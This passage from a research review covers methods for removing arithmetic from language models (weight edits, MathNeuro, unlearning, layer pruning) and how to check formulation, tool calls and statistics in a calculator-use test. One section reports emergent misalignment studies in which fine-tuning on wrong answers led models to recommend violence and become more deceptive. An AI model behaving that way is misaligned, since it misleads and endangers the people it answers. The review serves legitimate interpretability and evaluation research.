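| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| Logical deduction, three objects (BBH) | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| True-or-false expressions (BBH) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

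Across a wider set of tests, the edited model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74–86% on facts it had to recall, 66–74% on mathematics, and only 3–16% on memorised text.

Balanced Subnet is a useful comparison because it did similar damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 after the loss-curvature edit and to 23.6 after Balanced Subnet. But the loss-curvature edit lowered the GSM8K score by 22.8 points, while Balanced Subnet lowered it by only 6.5. A slight general decline in the model therefore does not fully explain the loss of arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues do not report a comparison with randomly chosen directions, which would be closer to the matched controls for neurons.

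The contrast between mathematics and computer science is only limited evidence that reasoning survived. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model that guesses scores about 10%. The fall in mathematics from 23.4% to 15.8% removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing, but the model wasn't very good at computer science to begin with, scoring 26%. The results on logic are stronger evidence, because the model scored well above chance on several of those tasks.

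One GSM8K problem shows the kind of damage that a calculator test needs. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The intact and edited models worked through the problem in the same words, and both correctly found 80 sheep in Charleston and 160 in Toulouse. Both then wrote 20 + 80 + 160, but the intact model got 260 and the edited model got 220. A calculator would have fixed that error. This is a single example, and Merullo and colleagues note that the two models' solutions were not always so similar.

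Merullo and colleagues offer two possible reasons why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them using precise directions that it rarely needs for anything else. The second reason would fit the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found, since a neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 is of little use in most text. Merullo and colleagues leave the question open, and add that a flat direction could be part of a more sophisticated procedure.

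The edit's main weakness for a calculator test is that it leaves too much arithmetic in place. The edited model still solved 44.7% of the GSM8K problems without help. A stronger edit might remove more arithmetic but also damage more of the model's factual memory. Recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, changed little, while accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model. Most word problems depend only on very common facts, such as the number of minutes in an hour, so the loss of rarer facts may not matter much.

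### MathNeuro: keep what reading needs, zero the rest

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that are important for mathematics but not for other text. Their method, MathNeuro, only requires running the model on some examples, without computing gradients.

It first gives every weight a score. Let $W_{ij}$ be the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$, and let $\lVert X_j^{(k)} \rVert_2$ be the overall strength of input $j$ while the model processes example $k$, calculated by squaring its activation at each token, adding the squares and taking the square root. Over $N$ examples, the score is

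$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j^{(k)} \rVert_2$$

A weight of 0.5 on an input of strength 4 adds 2 to the score, while a weight of 2 on an input of strength 0.1 adds only 0.2. So a small weight can outrank a large one if its input is stronger.

The researchers calculated one set of scores from mathematics problems and another from ordinary language tasks. In each layer, they took the highest-scoring $K$% of weights from each set and kept only those that were on the mathematics list but not on the language list:

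$$T_{\text{math}} = \text{Top}_K(\text{math}) \setminus \text{Top}_K(\text{non-math})$$

Then they set all the weights in $T_{\text{math}}$ to zero.

They tested this on five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using 500 mathematics problems and 500 language tasks, and repeated the procedure five times with different examples. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K. The language tasks came from either MMLU or RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams.

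Zeroing the selected weights left the models nearly unable to solve GSM8K problems. Scores on MMLU and RACE fell by about as much as when the researchers zeroed an equal number of random weights. When they skipped the subtraction and zeroed every weight that scored highly on mathematics, the models failed all three tests. Many of the weights that matter for mathematics are evidently also needed for reading.

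Selecting weights using the harder MATH problems gave much the same results. Weights selected using GSM8K were also necessary for MATH and two other sets of mathematics problems, while performance on commonsense questions and general text remained mostly intact. In the smallest Llama model, the selected weights made up only 1.5–1.8% of the total and were spread fairly evenly over the layers. With at least 100 examples, the lists of weights selected from different random samples overlapped by about 95%.

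The comparison with random weights has two limits. Zeroing random weights also does some harm, so matching its effect on reading doesn't mean that reading was undamaged. The researchers also tried eight values of $K$, from 0.01% to 15%, and reported the best one for each model, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would with a value fixed in advance.

A more serious problem for a calculator test is that the edited model can fail to set up the calculation at all. In one of the sample problems, Betty has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The intact model correctly worked out that she needs another $5. After one version of the edit, the model wrote that her grandparents gave her $2, then that they gave her $15, and then repeated sentences about gifts of $15 until it ran out of space. It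 never wrote down the doubling or the subtraction, so there was no expression to send to a calculator.

This is not surprising given how MathNeuro chooses its weights. A RACE question requires only reading, so after the subtraction the list can still contain weights for both formulation and calculation. A better comparison set for isolating calculation, which Christ and colleagues did not try, would be word problems that the model answers by writing only the expression. Subtracting the weights important for those problems should leave a list more specific to calculation.

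### One wrong answer, two possible causes

The sheep problem and the wallet problem each count as one wrong answer on GSM8K, even though the model formulated the first perfectly and didn't formulate the second at all.

For example, suppose a model writes the right expression for 90% of problems and calculates 75% of its expressions correctly. If the two abilities are independent, it solves 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% of the problems, the same as the intact OLMo-2. Its score could fall to about 44.7% either because it now calculates only 50% of its expressions correctly or because it now writes the right expression for only 60% of problems, with its arithmetic unharmed. A perfect calculator would raise the score to 90% in the first case but only to 60% in the second. An experimenter who knew only the 44.7% score might conclude in the second case that the model had failed to use its calculator properly.

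High scores on other tests do not show that a model can turn a word problem into an arithmetic expression either, because a model can answer questions about a passage and still be unable to do this.

An extreme case is Key Space Detection, one of the methods in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025), which leaves the weights unchanged. It first records the range of activations that GSM8K problems typically produce. Whenever a new question's activations fall inside that range, it stops the model and outputs "Your query is not valid." The model's arithmetic is completely intact, but its performance on GSM8K collapses while general knowledge and Python programming hardly change, which is an almost perfect result by the usual measures. If the experimenter added a calculator, the filter would presumably block the question before the model could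 call it, and the calculator would appear useless.

### Training a model to forget multiplication

Developers can also remove an ability by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers call this use of fine-tuning unlearning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to remove multiplication and division from a model but keep addition and subtraction.

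They built a small model for the purpose, with 300 million weights, and trained it on English text, equations and simple word problems. The numbers went up to 50 for addition and subtraction and up to 20 for multiplication and division. The trained model correctly answered 87.5% of additions and subtractions and 86.8% of multiplications and divisions.

The simplest of their three unlearning methods, Gradient Difference, trains the model to minimise

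$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

where $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on multiplication and division and $L_{\text{retain}}$ the loss on addition and subtraction. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at the first pair of operations and keeps it good at the second. Another method, Maximizing Entropy, replaces the first term with one that pushes the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens when it sees a multiplication or division. The third, Representation Misdirection, pushes the activations in some of the middle layers towards a random direction.

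All three methods nearly wiped out multiplication and division, but they also reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction by different amounts. Maximizing Entropy lowered accuracy to 1.3% on multiplication and division and to 79.5% on addition and subtraction. Representation Misdirection lowered it to 6.8% and 61.5%, respectively. So training can impair some operations much more than closely related ones, though the related ones also lose some accuracy.

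The amount of damage was hard to control, especially with Gradient Difference. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent after training with this method at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step.

| Learning rate | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 0.000007 | 90.8 | 83.3 |
| 0.000008 | 81.5 | 1.5 |
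| 0.00002 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.00003 | 80.3 | 28.0 |

A tiny increase in the learning rate took multiplication and division from almost unharmed to almost gone. Larger learning rates gave erratic results. It would be hard to reduce arithmetic ability by half this way.

Lee and colleagues mainly studied whether the forgetting lasts. They retrained the model on multiplication and division for up to 500 steps, and it quickly recovered both operations. They also trained the original model to imitate one that had never learned to multiply, until the two gave almost identical outputs. The imitator still relearned multiplication much faster than the model that had never learned it. The imitator's weights must have kept much of the ability, even though its behaviour didn't show it.

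A calculator test doesn't involve retraining, so it may not matter that the ability could return. But a model that can still partly work out a product without writing it down might treat the calculator's result differently from a model that can't work it out at all. Gradient Difference could also interfere with the test more directly, because it lowers the probability of the correct result after a multiplication. A model that learns to avoid writing 42 after 6 × 7 might also avoid 42 when the calculator has just returned it.

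Lee and colleagues removed multiplication more thoroughly through distillation, training a new model with random starting weights to imitate one that had unlearned multiplication. The new model learned to add and subtract but relearned multiplication much more slowly. They also found a compromise that takes less computation, which is to mix random noise into the unlearned model's weights and then repair it by distillation. More noise makes the removal more durable but the repair slower. With either method, a researcher studying calculator use would be testing a partly or wholly rebuilt model, which might not use tools as the original did.

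### Training a model on wrong answers

Researchers could train a model on wrong sums instead of making it forget arithmetic. Nobody appears to have tried this to test calculator use, but related experiments suggest that the training would change much more than the model's arithmetic.

The concern is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In the best-known case, researchers outside OpenAI fine-tuned the company's GPT-4o model on insecure code, and it then sometimes recommended violence in answer to questions unrelated to programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on wrong answers in eight subjects, including mathematics, with 6,000 questions per subject. Every set caused significant misalignment, and subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious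 ones.

According to the subtitle of *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment. The paper includes wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, which the researchers created by telling a model to write worked solutions that end in an incorrect answer, without hedging or hinting at a mistake. These solutions can go wrong in either the expression or the calculation, so training on them could also damage the model's ability to formulate problems. Training on wrong answers to bare sums would avoid that.

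The side effects can also be easy to miss. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. On the eight questions that researchers usually ask to detect emergent misalignment, one of the mathematics datasets produced no misaligned answers. A broader test found that it had made the models more deceptive. Domingues and colleagues measured this as

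$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

where $r$ is the rate of deceptive answers before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards. The average for this dataset was 0.31, which means that the rate rose by 31% of the distance to its maximum. A model that gave deceptive answers 60% of the time before fine-tuning would reach about 72%. The starting rates were indeed high, between 46% and 70%, and other language models did the scoring. Domingues and colleagues also warn that some answers could count as deceptive simply because the model had lost knowledge.

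A model that has learned to give wrong answers is a poor subject for a calculator test. It might receive 136 from the calculator and write 137 because of that training. The transcript would look the same as one from a model that uses its own arithmetic instead of the calculator's result.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Selectivity | Control over strength | Can arithmetic return? | Requirements |
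|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-curvature edit | Spares logic; harms recall of facts; leaves much arithmetic | Share of curvature kept; choice of layers | Possibly, with further training | Weights, gradients, millions of tokens of text |
| MathNeuro | Mostly spares reading and general knowledge; can destroy formulation | Share of weights on each list | No test reported | Weights, activations, a few hundred examples |
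| Unlearning | Can separate operations, with some loss | Learning rate, but the effect can be abrupt | Yes, quickly | Weights and further training |
| Training on wrong answers | Can change behaviour far beyond mathematics | Not established for arithmetic | Not established for arithmetic | Further training |

An experimenter can undo any of these changes by reloading the original weights, so the fourth column covers accidental recovery. Merullo and colleagues expect that memorised text could resurface with further training of their edited model, and the same may be true of arithmetic. Anyone who fine-tunes an impaired model, perhaps to teach it the format of a tool call, therefore needs to test its arithmetic again.

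Most of these methods require access to the model's weights. A customer could use a company's fine-tuning service to train a model on wrong answers without seeing the weights, but this method has the most worrying side effects. Only the developers of the strongest closed models could make the other edits to them.

Neither of the two edits that avoid training is ready to use in a calculator test. The loss-curvature edit seems to damage formulation less than MathNeuro does, but the model can still do too many of the sums. MathNeuro removes nearly all the mathematics, apparently including the part that a calculator can't replace. Li and colleagues also tested an older method that deletes neurons according to their relative importance for two datasets. Encouragingly, it removed performance on GSM8K and preserved Python programming, which resembles the writing of tool calls. But when they used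 it to remove programming instead, deleting just 0.01% of the neurons made the model produce nonsense.

Researchers could also make a run-time ablation permanent. For example, they could remove the 320 addition neurons that Du, Zheng and colleagues found in Llama3-8B by zeroing the weights that carry their output to the rest of the model. This edit would affect the model both while it calculates and while it copies the calculator's result, whereas software that intervenes at run time can switch the neurons off for the calculation and back on for the copying.

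## How do researchers check that arithmetic is gone and reasoning is not?

Before giving an impaired model a calculator test, researchers need to check that it fails at plain sums, still turns word problems into the right expressions, and can still write a tool call and use the result. Final answers on GSM8K depend on a mix of these abilities, so each check needs its own test. Researchers have built suitable tests, though mostly for other purposes.

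### Plain sums

The first check uses bare sums such as "342 + 516 =", always worded the same way, because wording alone can change the score. Kisako and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B answered 82.2% of short calculations correctly when they were written in digits but only 45.4% when they were written in words, as in "two times one plus three".

The arithmetic problems should vary in operation, number of digits and carrying. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that language models quickly get worse at arithmetic as the numbers grow, especially at multiplication. Baeumel and colleagues found that carrying seems to involve partly different neurons, so 342 + 516, which needs no carrying, should be in a different group from 347 + 485, which needs two carries.

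The score for each group matters more than the average, since a model that fails every multiplication problem but solves every addition problem would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of both.

*Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) shows how to vary difficulty while keeping the rest of the calculation the same. Its benchmark has 2,000 questions, 100 for each combination of number length (three to six digits) and number of operations (two to six). The researchers first generated expressions with six-digit numbers, then replaced the numbers with shorter ones, keeping the operations and brackets. If a model solves the three-digit version and fails the six-digit one, the longer numbers probably caused the failure. A language model then turned each expression into a word problem, so the wording is less tightly controlled than the arithmetic.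 To check that arithmetic is gone, an experimenter could use the expressions without the word problems.

Two useful ways to score a sum are to count exact answers and to record the probability that the model gives to the correct first token. The probability can reveal damage that the count misses. Suppose an impairment lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.5. The right answer still ranks first, so accuracy doesn't change, but the natural logarithm of the probability falls by about 0.59. The probability can also show that some ability remains when the model answers incorrectly. A model that gives 0.30 to the right answer and 0.35 to a wrong one fails the sum, but it clearly hasn't lost all trace of the answer.

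The first token is a fair test of arithmetic only if it contains the whole answer. Experimenters need to score the complete number for models that write one digit at a time, because the first token then contains only the leading digit. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* cites evidence that models can get the first digit of a result right and the last digit wrong.

Researchers should also run the test twice, once requiring immediate answers and once letting the model write out its steps, because an impairment may block only immediate answers.

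### The layer-pruning study

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used a test of this kind in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* to find out why damaged models fail at mathematics. Layer pruning means deleting whole layers to make a model smaller and faster. The researchers deleted one layer at a time from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and tested each pruned model on GSM8K, programming problems and summarising news articles. Deleting certain layers sharply lowered the mathematics and programming scores but hardly changed the summaries.

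Earlier work had mostly blamed such failures on text that degenerates into repetition. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often the models repeated four-token sequences and how similar their outputs were to one another. In Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely normal around the layers whose deletion sharply lowered mathematics scores. In Mistral, deleting layer 24 made the text far more repetitive without a matching fall in scores, because the model gave a valid answer before the repetition began.

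Shrestha and colleagues also tested whether the models could still calculate but could no longer hold a chain of thought together. They used 200 problems of the form "Question: What is (7 + 5) - 6? Answer:", looked only at the first token of the answer, and allowed only the digits 0 to 9. Deleting layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both the accuracy and the log-probability of the right digit. Because the model had to write only one token, a broken chain of thought can't explain the failures. The layers that mattered for these problems also roughly matched the ones that mattered for GSM8K. The researchers concluded that pruning causes "a degradation of arithmetic capability itself".

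One pruned model's answer to a word problem fits that conclusion. Gary starts with 4 chickens and ends up with 8 times as many, each laying 6 eggs a day, and the question is how many eggs he collects in a week. The model wrote 4 × 8 = 32, then 32 × 6 = 364, then 364 × 7 = 2448. Each multiplication is the right step, but the last two results are wrong.

The 200 sums rule out a broken chain of thought, but they don't fully rule out a failure to understand the question. A model that can no longer keep track of brackets would also get (7 + 5) − 6 wrong, and the same study found that pruning damaged bracket matching in code. Shrestha and colleagues do not report a question in the same format that needs no calculation, such as "What is the second number in (7 + 5) − 6?" Such a question would help to distinguish a failure to understand from a failure to calculate.

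Kisako and colleagues used two similar tasks, choosing the first step of a calculation and restating an expression, and intact Qwen3-8B scored 100% on both. But they scored only the first token, so a model could get full marks for restating an expression and still get the rest of it wrong.

Deleting a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy on the sums from 72.5% to 29%. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so the pruned models could still do some arithmetic. Fine-tuning them on the original models' answers raised accuracy to 51.1%.

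Pruning lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 79.3% to 0.9%, but arithmetic errors alone could explain a drop that large. If a model gets each step's arithmetic right 29% of the time, it will complete a four-step problem only about 0.7% of the time (0.29⁴), however well it reasons. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing about formulation from a word-problem score close to zero.

### Asking for the expression only

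The second check therefore asks for the expression and leaves out the calculation. Cheng, Cao and colleagues posed each GSM8K problem in four forms:

- The full problem, with a number as the answer: how much does Weng earn for 50 minutes at $12 an hour?
- The bare calculation, 12 × (50/60).
- The same story, but with the expression 12 × (50/60) as the answer.
- The story with letters, where Weng earns x dollars an hour and works for y minutes, and the answer is x × (y/60).

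In the forms that ask for an expression, the instructions told the model that it did not need to simplify it.

The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on each form when it could write out a chain of thought first.

| Form | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| Bare calculation | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
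| Expression with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| Expression with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The gains on full problems are close to the gains on bare calculations, which suggests that calculation was what held these models back when they answered immediately. But without written steps, Llama-3 8B formulated the right expression with letters for only 45.7% of problems, and Qwen2.5 32B for 76.8%. An impaired model's formulation score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the intact model's score on the same form.

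Even the choice of letters can affect the score slightly. When Cheng, Cao and colleagues replaced x, y and z with random letters, Llama-3 8B's score dropped from 45.7% to 41.0%. Experimenters who changed the letters between the two runs could mistake a difference of that size for damage.

Whether a model is weaker at calculation or formulation depends on the problems. On SVAMP, a set of word problems that need only one operation, even the smallest Llama models were often better at calculating than at writing the expression. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) studied harder mathematics set in everyday situations and attributed about 80% of three models' failures to formulation. Experimenters should choose problems that the intact model formulates well, since otherwise it has little formulation skill for the impairment to preserve.

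The same paper also measures "sufficiency", which is how reliably a correct formulation leads to a correct answer. This could be a useful way to check whether an impairment succeeded. If it did, formulation accuracy should stay the same and sufficiency should fall sharply, because the model would still set problems up correctly but get the answers wrong.

Scoring expressions is harder than scoring numbers. To score expressions with numbers, Cheng, Cao and colleagues used a program that compares values. It would presumably accept 10 in place of 12 × (50/60), since they are equal. An intact model could then earn marks by calculating the answer, which an impaired model can't do, and the difference in scores would look like a loss of formulation ability. Expressions with letters instead of numbers avoid this problem because there is nothing to calculate.

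The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge answers that were expressions with letters. It agreed with human scoring on 94% of 120 samples, but one of its mistakes was to accept 12y when the right answer was (12/x)y. Substituting random numbers for the letters and comparing the results would have exposed that error.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, divide the work more finely. They argue that a model recognises the type of problem, plans the operations, assigns numbers to them and then calculates, each in its own band of layers. An irrelevant clause especially disrupts the planning. If they are right, a formulation test should record which kind of mistake the model makes. For Weng's wages, 12 × 50 leaves out an operation, while 12 × (15/60) uses the right operations with a wrong number. The second kind deserves special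 attention because Du, Tang and colleagues saw their impaired model corrupt the numbers it was supposed to calculate with.

Some evidence suggests that an impairment can separate formulation from calculation. Cheng, Cao and colleagues took activations from a problem that required 5 + 3 and inserted them, one layer at a time, while Llama-3 8B was working on 11 − 7. At layers 13 and 14, the insertion raised the probability of 18, the answer to 11 + 7, so it had transferred the addition but not the numbers. At layers 15 and 16 the numbers began to transfer too, and from layer 18 the model answered 8. Damage confined to layer 18 and above should therefore leave the choice of operation intact. However, the experiment used one- and two-step problems with immediate answers. A model that writes out its working uses every layer for each token, including the tokens that set up the next step, so the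 same damage could still affect formulation.

### Recalculating a chain of thought

An older method separates the two skills using only a model's ordinary solutions. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) trained small models to imitate the chains of thought of much larger ones. They scored the small models' solutions as written, then again after a program had recalculated every equation. If a model writes 5 + 5 = 11 and then 11 × 2 = 22, the program replaces 11 with 10, carries the 10 into the next equation and gets 20. In the solution about Gary's chickens, it would change 364 to 192 and 2448 to 1344, the right answer.

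The table shows two models' accuracy, in percent, on three sets of word problems. One is T5 XXL, a model with 11 billion weights that Magister and colleagues trained in this way. The other is PaLM, the model with 540 billion weights that T5 XXL imitated.

| Problems | T5 XXL, as written | T5 XXL, recalculated | PaLM, as written | PaLM, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.0 | 38.2 | 56.9 | 58.6 |
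| MAWPS | 70.4 | 88.2 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| ASDiv | 42.1 | 60.7 | 73.9 | 72.6 |

Arithmetic errors lowered the smaller model's score by between 16 and 19 points on each set but lowered PaLM's very little. If an impairment removes only arithmetic, the score for the answers as written should fall steeply, while the score after recalculation should stay at the intact model's level. If the recalculated score falls too, the model is probably setting up problems wrongly.

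The method can correct only the equations that the model writes down, and the model never sees the corrections. If an impaired model calculates a negative number of apples, it may change its plan, and recalculating that line afterward won't restore the original plan. Recalculation must also have spoiled some of PaLM's correct answers on ASDiv, because the score fell by 1.3 points.

The model doesn't call the program or read its output, although Magister and colleagues describe the program as an external calculator. The recalculated score estimates what the model could achieve if every calculation in its solution were right, but it doesn't show that the model can use a calculator.

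### Writing a call and using the result

The third check needs at least three short tests that involve no calculation. The model copies numbers of various lengths, writes a tool call for a given expression, and states the answer when the transcript already contains a finished call and the correct result.

Damage to a model's arithmetic can easily extend to the skills it needs to use a calculator. When Shrestha and colleagues deleted layer 23 from Qwen, the model left many more brackets unbalanced in its code. If a model sends "12 * (50/60" to a calculator, it will get an error even though it set up the problem correctly. Copying numbers needs its own test because the neurons that produce the result of a sum may also help the model write a number it has just read.

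*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) describes a narrow fault in tool calls. Quantization saves memory by storing weights with fewer bits. In one family of tasks, a Polish model with 7 billion weights called two different tools correctly, but when it needed a third, it put the tool's name in the wrong field and the software rejected the call. An automatic repair step rescued five of the six affected tasks, so the error in those five was evidently in the format of the call. Experimenters should therefore count rejected calls separately from calls that contain the wrong expression.

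Prejzner also built tasks that vary the number of tool calls needed to reach the same answer. Each item asks for an average temperature in Fahrenheit. At the lowest level, the prompt contains the readings and the model has to answer without tools. Higher levels require one, two or four calls to weather and unit-conversion tools. One of the four-call versions includes a trap, in which the model must take the first city from a list of nearby cities that isn't sorted by distance. Because an item's correct answer is the same at every level, a difference between levels can't come from one number being harder to produce than another.

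The table shows how many items the 7-billion-weight model passed, and how many were passed by the 11-billion-weight model its developers derived it from. The figures in brackets also count some failed answers that contained the right number. In those answers, the 11B model typically gave a bare number where the software expected text, and the 7B model put the number in a labelled field. The bracketed 7B figure is an upper bound because it also does not penalize an extra call that the software had rejected.

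| Rung | 11B, 8-bit | 11B, 3-bit | 7B, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls, with tools explicitly forbidden | 1 of 10 | Not run | 0 of 10 |
| One call | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Two calls | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Four calls, with the trap | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Four calls, no trap | 2 of 10 (9) | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 (7) |

The models mostly failed the bottom rung, which appears to test internal arithmetic, for reasons other than arithmetic. In eight of ten cases, the 11B model averaged all four readings in the prompt when the question asked for the average of only two. The 7B model called tools in every case, despite the instruction not to. An experimenter who looked only at the scores would conclude that neither model could calculate.

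Prejzner found several faults in the scoring too. In the first version of the bottom rung, the prompt didn't forbid tools, but the scoring program failed any model that used one. Four of the 11B model's ten answers contained the right number and failed only because the model had used a tool. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the program also rejected correct answers if the model had rounded intermediate results. That error made performance appear to collapse between 4 and 3 bits, when it actually collapsed between 3 and 2.

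The ladder is also too small to support firm conclusions. On its own, the rise from 1 of 10 to 9 of 10 has a p-value of 0.0078, which means that a difference this lopsided would rarely arise by chance. But Prejzner made twelve such comparisons, so at least one was fairly likely to look impressive by luck. The usual correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Two pairs of items on the bottom rung were duplicates, leaving eight distinct items. Even if all eight changed from fail to pass, the p-value would be 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, so no result could have met the standard. Nine distinct items that all changed in the same direction would have been just enough. Prejzner therefore calls the effect exploratory.

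A similar ladder would suit a calculator test, but the tool would have to do all the arithmetic. Prejzner's tools convert temperatures but leave the averaging to the model, so even the top rungs require the model to do some arithmetic itself.

### Controls and several strengths

Good scores on these tests mean little without matched controls. Du, Zheng and colleagues, for example, switched off random neurons for comparison. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) includes similar random controls among more than 84 conditions per model.

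Experimenters also need tests of reasoning that doesn't involve numbers, because they can't tell from a model's activity alone which abilities an impairment will leave intact. Du, Tang and colleagues switched off arithmetic features that are also active while the model works on logic puzzles, yet its score on those puzzles was essentially unchanged.

Testing only one strength of intervention can also mislead. Prejzner's 11B model passed 81% of the main tasks at 8 bits, 84% at 6, 75% at 5, 54% at 4, 72% at 3 and 4% at 2. Anyone who tested only the 8-bit and 4-bit versions would wrongly expect the 3-bit version to do even worse. By testing several strengths, an experimenter can look for a range in which the model can no longer do arithmetic but still formulates problems as well as before. The best setting will look a little better than it is because it was selected partly by chance, so the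 final scores should come from problems that weren't used to select it.

Repeated runs also matter because scores can vary widely between them. When Prejzner added some randomness to the 8-bit model's word choice, it passed 8, 49 and 48 of the same 67 tasks in three runs.

The rules for extracting answers from a model's output need to suit both the original and the impaired model. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the extraction rule for one model's GSM8K answers, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same text. If an impairment slightly changes how a model formats its answers, a strict rule could mark correct answers wrong, and researchers could mistake this for lost arithmetic.

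### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

Each score also needs an interval, because it comes from a limited number of questions. Suppose a model writes the right expression for 160 of 200 problems, or 80%. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200}} = 0.80 \pm 0.055$$

The model's accuracy on problems of this kind could plausibly be from 74.5% to 85.5%. With 50 problems, that range would be twice as wide. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* used only 50 to 100 GSM8K problems per condition, and sensibly uses those scores to judge only the direction and rough size of changes.

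This formula doesn't work near zero, where the arithmetic score should be. If the model gets none of 200 sums right, the formula gives an interval of zero width. A better approach is to ask how accurate the model could be and still fail every sum. A model with a true accuracy of 1.5% would get all 200 wrong about 5% of the time, so a score of zero makes an accuracy much above 1.5% unlikely.

It is easier to show that arithmetic is gone than that formulation is intact, because the loss of arithmetic is a large change. To show that formulation is intact, researchers must show that it has barely changed, and an ordinary significance test can't do that. If the test finds no significant difference between the original and impaired models, they may be equally good at formulation, or the test may have been too small to detect the damage.

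Suppose the intact model formulates 160 of 200 problems correctly and the impaired model 150, with 25 problems that only the intact model gets right and 15 that only the impaired model does. The difference is not significant (p is about 0.15), but the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 1. A report could therefore truthfully say that the impairment caused no significant drop in formulation, even though the data are compatible with an 11-point loss. That loss would be serious, because a calculator can't correct a wrong expression.

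*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a recipe for claims of this kind. Before the test, the experimenter declares a margin, the largest difference that would still count as "the same". The claim holds only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies inside the margin. For formulation, only a loss matters, so the interval just has to stay above the lower limit. The example fails this requirement with a margin of 5 points.

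Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none came with a margin set in advance. Singh also shows that models with similar scores can get different problems right. Two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 GSM8K problems, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong, with each version right on about half of these.

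That rate of disagreement determines how many questions a test needs. If $p_d$ is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, and $m$ is the margin, Singh's formula gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 p_d$$

The two constants set the risk of wrongly declaring the models equivalent at 5% and the chance of confirming a true equivalence at 80%. Singh's test is slightly more lenient than the recipe above because it requires only a 90% interval to fit inside the margin. In the example, the models disagree on 40 of 200 problems, so $p_d$ is 0.2. A margin of 5 points then requires about 495 problems, and a margin of 2 points requires about 3,100. Both figures assume that the impairment has not harmed formulation. If it has harmed formulation slightly, the experimenter will need more problems to show that the harm is within the margin.

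## What does comparing the impaired and intact model, with and without a calculator, show?

Once the impaired model has passed its checks, an experimenter tests it and the intact model on the same word problems, with and without the calculator, which gives four accuracy scores. No published study appears to report all four for a model with impaired arithmetic. The closest study removes factual knowledge instead of arithmetic and offers a search tool instead of a calculator.

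### A similar experiment with facts and a search tool

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, wanted models that take facts from the documents they are given, not from memory. They trained small models from scratch on text after a program replaced the names of people, places and other entities with labels such as PERSON184. A model that never sees a politician's name can't learn where that politician was born, but it can still learn grammar and follow an argument. For comparison, they trained a standard version of each model on the same text with the names left in.

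The models then went through much the same stages as a calculator test. In the pair with 1.7 billion weights and 10 billion tokens of training text, the standard model correctly answered 27.3% of the questions in LAMA, a test of factual recall, and the model trained without names answered 2.1%. On three commonsense tests that supplied the necessary facts, the model trained without names scored 3.5 to 5.5 points higher than the standard one, so its reasoning was no worse. Finally, both models could choose between searching Wikipedia and answering directly. The table shows their scores and how often they searched, in percent.

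| Questions | Standard model, score | Trained without names, score | Standard model, searches | Trained without names, searches |
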